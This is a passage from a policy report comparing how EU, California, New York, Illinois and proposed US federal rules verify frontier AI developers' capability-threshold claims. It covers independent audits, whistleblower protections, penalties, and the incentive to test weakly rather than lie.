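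Small increases could also add up, because a model that avoided outside testing under this exemption might complete the rest of the risk assessment and become the reference for its successor. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting only reference models that outsiders have tested.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A developer could search in good faith and find no one, since few groups can test a model for help with biological weapons. But it could also discourage applicants by offering poor access or demanding strict confidentiality. The AI Office should ask who applied, what terms the developer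 offered and why it rejected any applicants.

A developer can break the EU's rules with an honest but weak test. The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and so does the Code's standard for elicitation. The Code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, far longer than Apollo Research and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Commission would still have to show what the state of the art required in a particular case, which could be difficult while the science is changing quickly.

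### California

California relies mainly on publication. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to use any.

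A summary can leave out most of what a reader needs to check the claim. The company may also redact trade secrets and security information, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, which could help the state's Attorney General in a later case. The law doesn't give state officials the power to test a model.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception therefore protects an honest developer that ran a decent test and got the wrong answer, but it might not protect one that honestly believed a very weak test, because that belief may not have been reasonable.

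The Attorney General could also argue that a statement is misleading even though its number is accurate, for example if a developer published only a raw score that the model's refusals to answer had lowered, and concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. No court seems to have decided such a case.

A large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, so a weak test is a breach if the framework promised a stronger one. This gives developers a reason to promise something vague like "appropriate elicitation", which they probably can't be found to have breached, rather than something specific like testing with 100 million tokens per task. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, but doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests.

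Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A report with several false statements might count as several violations, but a great many violations would be needed to match the EU's maximum for a large company.

### New York and Illinois

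New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that the state's Attorney General could sue large developers that failed to report or made false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California, New York relies on the developer's own testing.

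Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the most significant difference from the California and New York laws, neither of which required independent audits when Illinois passed its own.

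The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as approved by the Senate, contains useful protections. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

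The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, not whether the model is dangerous. If a developer's framework allows testing with a small token budget and the developer used one, it may pass the audit with a score that is weak evidence of what the model can do. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

The fine for skipping the audit is low enough that a company might save money by paying it. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that an audit thorough enough to re-run some of a developer's evaluations would cost $1 million or more. However, a basic compliance audit may cost less, and the bad publicity and higher fine for a repeat violation would probably deter a well-known company.

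Illinois has the same ban on false statements as California, with the same good-faith exception. The Senate's text also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to verify. This could help a regulator build a complete list of below-threshold claims.

### The federal proposal and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a stronger federal system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

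The bill would address weak tests in two ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company couldn't avoid a breach by promising very little, and the verifier would assess how well the company monitored its risks. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since a company will usually expect large benefits from its own model.

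The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The risk of losing its licence would make a verifier's approval more informative than a statement that carried no penalty for being false, but the penalty would apply only if an official discovered that the safeguards were inadequate.

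Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If it passed, the country would have one stronger set of rules, but states could no longer use their own rules to make up for weak federal enforcement. Their attorneys general could still opt in to enforcing the federal penalties.

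The bill hasn't become law. The House referred it to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what shape AI policy will take. Unless the bill passes before that Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

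The main federal arrangement is voluntary for now. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would risk mainly its reputation. A good external auditor could still produce valuable evidence, but a regulator should judge that evidence by the auditor's access and independence, and give it no extra weight because the company signed the accord.

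### Whistleblowers

Employees can detect some violations that auditors would probably miss. An engineer may know that the team discarded four bad runs or changed the threshold after seeing the score. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of finding a particular lie, and five employees know about it. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of detection rises to 59%, which would nearly double the deterrent effect of any fine.

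Whistleblowers are less likely to reveal a weak test, because the team may not know it is weak. They are also less useful when only one or two people know about a lie.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people in the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe the information. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but not over false statements.

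An employee in another role who comes across a discarded result isn't covered by these special protections, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them. Staff of outside evaluators don't seem to be covered either, because they don't work for the developer. They may be the most likely to notice a false claim, but their confidentiality agreements may stop them from revealing it.

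Illinois has similar protections. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law has none. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't list any, and it is unclear whether the bill would leave California's in place.

In Europe, companies that follow the Code should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the existing legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. The Commission launched a reporting tool in November 2025.

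To help outsiders find problems after release, the Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules.

### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws for falsely claiming that a model was below a threshold. This isn't very surprising, because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect.

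The lack of cases can still weaken deterrence, because a developer has to guess its chance of being caught. If years pass without a case, developers may reasonably conclude that the chance is close to zero, and even a $600 million fine would then deter little. A regulator could change this impression by announcing how many claims it has checked, including those where it found nothing wrong.

The Commission's ability to check claims depends on its staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for higher pay to attract technical specialists. The power to test models does little to deter misreporting if developers know the Commission's staff don't have time to use it.

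### Whether heavy penalties discourage testing

Some people worry that heavy penalties would make developers test less or reveal less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A company's lawyers may also prefer that it never test for a dangerous ability, because it can't misreport a result it doesn't have.

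This is a serious objection to a law that punishes false statements but doesn't require testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a test will give a bad result, which would cost it the $83 million in the earlier example. On average, testing would cost it about $17 million. If it can legally skip the test, it has a strong reason to do so, and a larger penalty for lying doesn't weaken that reason.

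A regulator can deter developers from skipping a test by requiring it. If it publishes a list of compulsory tests, its chance of detecting a missing result is close to 100%, so a penalty of a little over $17 million would make skipping the test unprofitable for the developer. Deterring the same developer from lying after a bad result would take a penalty of about $167 million if the chance of detection were 50%. The regulator can also refuse approval until the developer supplies the result, which may work better than any fine.

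Penalties should also depend on what the developer said, not on what the model can do. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous result may have to add safeguards, but it shouldn't pay a fine for finding the danger. The good-faith exceptions in California and Illinois help for the same reason, as would leniency for developers that correct their own mistakes.

It is harder to stop developers from testing badly. If the developer in this example weakens its test enough to halve the chance of a bad result, it saves about $8 million on average without lying. Heavier penalties for false statements make weak testing more attractive, because it is then much safer than lying.

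A regulator therefore needs a rule about the quality of the test as well as the honesty of the report. In the worked example, the estimate of danger was still 5.9% with misstatement and selective disclosure ruled out. If the law also halved the chance of weak elicitation, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, low enough for the regulator to approve the model. The state laws leave most decisions about elicitation to developers' own frameworks. The EU can require stronger elicitation but hasn't yet shown how strictly it will do so.
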